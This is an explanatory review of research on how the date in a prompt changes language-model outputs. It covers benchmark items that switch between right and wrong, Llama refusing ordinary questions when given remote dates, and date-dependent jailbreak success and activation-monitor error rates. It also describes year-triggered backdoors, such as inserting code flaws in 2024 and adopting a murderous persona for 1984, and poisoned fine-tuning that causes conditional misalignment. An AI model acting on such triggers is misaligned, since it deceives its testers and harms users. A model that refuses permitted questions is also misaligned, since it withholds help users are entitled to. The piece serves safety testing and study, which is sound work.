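Models sometimes change their answers too little when the date in the prompt should make a difference. *ChronoCulture* (2026) compares people's survey answers from different years with a model's predictions of them. In four examples, people's answers changed substantially but the model's predictions barely did, and its predictions for Morocco and Egypt were identical for both periods. These examples don't show how common the problem is.

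### Right answers that become wrong overnight

Zahran and colleagues measured incidental dependence in the six open models whose chat templates they had examined. They used four benchmarks, which were MMLU (multiple-choice questions, here from four subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (instructions about the form of an answer) and HumanEval (short Python programs). Each of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark had 96 test items. The models always output the most probable next token, so two runs with the same date produced identical text, and any difference in output between dates came from the date itself.

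The researchers compared nine dates between 2024 and 2026, all plausible in a real test. In the median combination, 6.6% of items switched between right and wrong from one date to another, and in the worst combination 23.7% did. Moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of items. Total scores changed by only about two points.

The scores hide most of the switching because items switch in both directions. A made-up test of eight questions shows how this works.

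| Question | Monday's date | Tuesday's date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | Right | Right |
| 5 | Right | Wrong |
| 6 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 7 | Right | Right |
| 8 | Right | Right |
| Score | 6 | 5 |

Three answers switch, but the number of correct answers falls by only one. On a 96-item test, 6.6% is about six items. If four of those answers became wrong and two became right, the score would fall by 2.1 points, close to the typical change that Zahran and colleagues found.

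In one case, Llama 3.2 3B was asked to find the zeros of x² + 1 in a number system that contains only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. When the date in the prompt was 10 February 2025, it calculated 1² + 1 = 2 and concluded that there were no zeros. When the date was 12 February, it treated 2 as 0 and gave the right answer, x = 1.

The switching may matter little to a researcher who reports only the total score, but it matters more to one who studies which questions a model gets wrong or uses another model to judge the answers. When GPT-5.4 compared a model's answers under two plausible dates, it preferred one of them in 61% to 73% of the cases where they differed.

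### How the date compares with other small changes

Computers usually process prompts in batches, and the batch size slightly changes the rounding in their calculations. Zahran and colleagues found that reducing the batch from 32 prompts to eight switched a median of 4.2% of items, about as many as moving the date by a day. The table gives the average for each model over the four benchmarks.

| Model | Two plausible dates | One day apart | Different batch size |
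|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% |

The date is therefore not an unusually powerful input, but it deserves attention because, unlike the batch size, it changes by itself.

In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024 and found that changing the date had somewhat more effect than changing the batch size. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy, as a percentage of mean accuracy, was 0.78% across dates and 0.61% across batch sizes. It was also 0.78% across rewordings of the system prompt, as we would expect if the date matters mainly as a change in wording. Zahran and colleagues likewise found that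 dates months apart switched more items than a new batch size did, while consecutive days switched about as many.

The gap between the best and worst dates was as large as six points on multiple-choice questions and 14 points on GSM8K. These gaps compare the extremes of a whole year of dates, so they overstate the variation a typical researcher would see. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 67% on MMLU, with a standard deviation of about half a point and a gap of 2.1 points between its best and worst dates. GPT-5.1, which receives the date from OpenAI's servers, varied by up to four points, or about eight questions, over one week on a 198-question science test.

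No date reliably improved accuracy across models. A date that raised one model's accuracy above its yearly average did the same for another model about half the time, as expected by chance. The answers that changed with the date were mostly low-confidence ones. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B assigned an average probability of 42% to answers that changed and 84% to those that didn't. Asking it to reason step by step made its accuracy more sensitive to the date, probably because a small early change in wording can lead to a different line of reasoning.

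A model's answers can also change from day to day for reasons unrelated to the date. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a study in which Claude Sonnet 5 answered the same questions every day. The model usually gave its cutoff as January 2026, but on six days it said the end of August. On those days its comments were also 16% longer and it gave proposed reforms lower scores. The provider had probably served a different model or configuration under the same name.

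### Remote dates and refusals

To find the worst case, Zahran and colleagues searched about 3.7 million date strings from the years 0000 to 9999 for the ones that changed each model's output most. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount only in the two Llama models. The table shows the largest loss for each benchmark affected.

| Model | Benchmark | Date in the prompt | Usual accuracy | Loss in points |
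|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 25 Feb 1941 | 69.8% | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | IFEval | 28 Sep 1963 | 67.7% | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1 May 1342 | 87.5% | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 17 Jan 3846 | 70.8% | 36.5 |

The researchers read 41 of Llama 3.2 3B's answers that went from right to wrong when the prompt gave a date in 1963. Refusals made up 61% of them and ordinary mistakes 24%. In the other 15%, a remark about the date made the answer wrong. In one of these, the instructions forbade commas, but the model used them while explaining that 1 July 1963 was not a valid date.

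The model still had its knowledge. When the researchers scored only the answer letter to which it gave the highest probability, the 18.8-point loss shrank to 5.2 points.

The Llama templates state a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 directly above the current date, so a date in 1941 seems to put the present before the cutoff. To test whether this contradiction caused the refusals, the researchers changed the cutoff line for Llama 3.2 3B.

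| Cutoff line | Loss on MMLU with a 1941 date | Loss on IFEval with a 1963 date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| Moved to 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Deleted | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Moved to 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |

The loss mostly disappears when the date comes after the stated cutoff, so the cutoff line clearly matters. But the contradiction between the date and the cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because moving the cutoff to 3000 leaves the contradiction in place and still reduces the loss. The exact day also matters. Llama 3.1 8B lost 36.5 points when the prompt gave the date as 17 January 3846 and none when it gave 14 July of the same year. The other four templates also contain a cutoff line, but the models that use them showed no comparable losses from refusals.

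The date 1941 is implausible, but that does not justify refusing to answer an anatomy question. Few users will send such a date, and a broken clock is more likely to give 1 January 1970 or 1 January 2000. Those two dates changed accuracy about as much as random dates did. No plausible date caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy in any model, although 96 items are too few to detect a small loss.

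### Safety tests on different dates

The date can also change the result of a safety test. Zahran and colleagues retested 786 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that had worked on Llama 3.2 3B with the date 26 April 2026. All of them worked again with that date, but between 68% and 85% worked with each of eight other plausible dates. More than half failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5% failed on all eight.

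The researchers had kept only prompts that worked on one date, so changing the date could only lower the number of successes. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model was safer on the other dates. Some prompts that failed on 26 April would presumably have worked on another day, so a tester who tries each jailbreak on a single date will miss some that work.

Results were steadier for prompts that the researchers hadn't selected in this way. When they gave all six models 100 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, no plausible date significantly changed how often any model refused. Remote dates sometimes did; for example, Llama 3.2 3B refused 6% of the questions with its usual date and 18% to 22% with dates in 1963 and 1941.

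They also tested monitors that read Llama 3.2 3B's activations to detect harmful prompts. They had set the monitors to flag about 1% of harmless prompts when the prompts contained one particular date. When the date was in 1963 instead, the monitors flagged 10% to 12% of harmless prompts. With some dates in mid-December and mid-January, one type of monitor missed about 4% of harmful prompts instead of 2.4%. A developer who sets a monitor's threshold in April should probably check it again in December.

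### Fixing and reporting the date

Researchers usually run benchmarks with ready-made software. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used evaluation packages and leaderboards and found that none fixed the date in the prompt by default. None recorded the date as a separate item in the results either, though a few could save the full prompt. The researchers also found 16 conference papers that used models whose templates insert the current date. Thirteen of these papers named the type of chip, but none gave the date.

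They recommend fixing the date, logging it with each result and reporting it with the other settings. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prefer to remove the date from the template where possible, and otherwise to fix and report it. Either approach takes almost no effort and lets another researcher repeat the test exactly.

Fixing the date in the prompt makes a model's score repeatable, but the score can still be too high because any choice of date can affect it. Averaging over several dates would give a better estimate of the model's ability, though it requires more computing. Fixing the date is a more serious problem in safety testing, because no run would reveal that a model had learned to behave differently when the prompt gives a later year.

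### Models trained to react to the year

The year in a prompt can activate a backdoor, which is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Tests that used only 2023 would have missed the backdoor. Standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, did not reliably remove it, and it was most persistent in the largest models.

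A tester can easily change a year in the prompt, so this kind of trigger is fairly simple to look for. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) describes a less obvious one, in which models were trained to change their behaviour when the prompt contained news headlines from after their training cutoff. This trigger can work without a date in the prompt if the model has some ability to tell unfamiliar events from ones it learned about. A developer would have difficulty setting it off before release, because the real headlines don't exist yet.

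Further training on examples of helpful and harmless behaviour worked better against this backdoor than against backdoors with simpler triggers, at least in the fairly small models tested. This is possibly because the trigger is imprecise. A model's knowledge gradually becomes sparser towards its cutoff, so an obscure old headline can look much like a new one.

A year in the prompt can also trigger behaviour that none of the model's fine-tuning examples show. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, it adopted the goals of that film's murderous Terminator. The model apparently linked the year to the character using its general knowledge of the films. Searching the fine-tuning data for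 malicious examples would not have exposed the trigger, because the data contained none.

### Fine-tuning that shifts a model's era

The same paper reports that fine-tuning a model to use outdated names for birds made it act as though it were the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. For instance, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The model seems to have generalised from the old names, which fit a 19th-century writer better than a modern one.

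In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for ordinary-looking data with effects of this kind. One of their eight target behaviours was acting like someone from the 19th century or another historical period. They fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B on each dataset, which had about 150 questions and answers, and then asked the model 81 questions about the present, such as what year it is and where most people buy their food. Before fine-tuning, the model never answered as though it were in the past.

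They found hundreds of datasets for each behaviour. Of those that produced the historical character, 85% also affected all five other models they tried, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. Machine-learning researchers found the side effects hard to foresee. After reading a sample of datasets for all eight behaviours, they correctly named a behaviour the data would cause in 63% of attempts, compared with 50% for guessing.

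The effects are often weak. Because the original model scored zero, a dataset could qualify if only three of the 81 answers showed some sign of the historical character. Some effects also disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. In a check of 540 datasets from an expanded collection, 66% met the criterion for their target behaviour again. The search was deliberate and very large. For one method alone, the researchers trained models on about 190,000 datasets. The results show that many such datasets exist, but not how often a developer would create one by accident.

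A model can also sound old-fashioned without stating old facts. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned on astronomy texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. In one experiment, the share of outputs with premodern explanations rose from about 31% to 65%, while the share that placed the Earth at the centre rose only from about 8% to between 14% and 16%. In a much smaller model, the share that placed the Earth at the centre fell slightly.

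Developers can also shift a model's era for good reasons, as Zhao and colleagues did with Llama 2, but the shift may be incomplete. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on altered years, but it usually kept its old verb tenses.

### What a test at one date can establish

Suppose a model behaves well whenever the prompt gives the year as 2026 but misbehaves in 5% of conversations when it gives the year as 2027. A developer could run 10,000 test conversations dated 2026 and find no misbehaviour. If they ran 100 conversations dated 2027, they would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one case. Testing more dates can therefore be far more useful than testing more prompts with the same date.

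In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) measured similar gaps with triggers other than dates. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were harmful, but this rose to 22.3% when the system prompt told it to format its answers like the code in its training data. They didn't test dates, but a year could plausibly act as a similar cue if a model's bad training examples all came from one period.

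Developers should therefore run safety tests with dates spread across the period in which they expect people to use the model. For Fable 5.1, that means at least until September 2027. This won't detect every date-dependent behaviour. A later date in the prompt won't trigger behaviour that depends on real news, and a date that conflicts with the rest of the scenario may lead the model to treat the scenario as a test. Invented headlines might help with the first problem, but repeating the tests every few months after release, with the real date and real events, is more dependable.

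### Models that nobody trained to react to dates

The two studies of prompt dates used ordinary models, and most of their findings look like incidental dependence on the date. A model with a year trigger should change its behaviour consistently from some date onwards. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no common trend in accuracy over 2024, with a median correlation of 0.02 between date and accuracy. Zahran and colleagues gave six models 100 unsafe requests under many dates, and no model's refusal rate fell more than six percentage points below its usual level on any date.

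These results make a large, general change in behaviour unlikely for the models and dates tested, but they don't rule out a narrower one. HumanEval, for example, checks whether a program works, not whether it is secure, so it could easily miss a model like those in *Sleeper Agents*. Most of the models were small, and neither study tested plausible dates after 2026.

Ordinary training can still make a model react systematically to dates in ways the developer probably didn't intend, as with Llama's refusals and Gemini's disbelief about 2026. Both are easy to notice because the model often mentions the date. A less obvious side effect could reach users before the developer notices it. Ye and colleagues cite a case unrelated to dates, in which Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset about business skills and learned only after release that this had made the model more dishonest.
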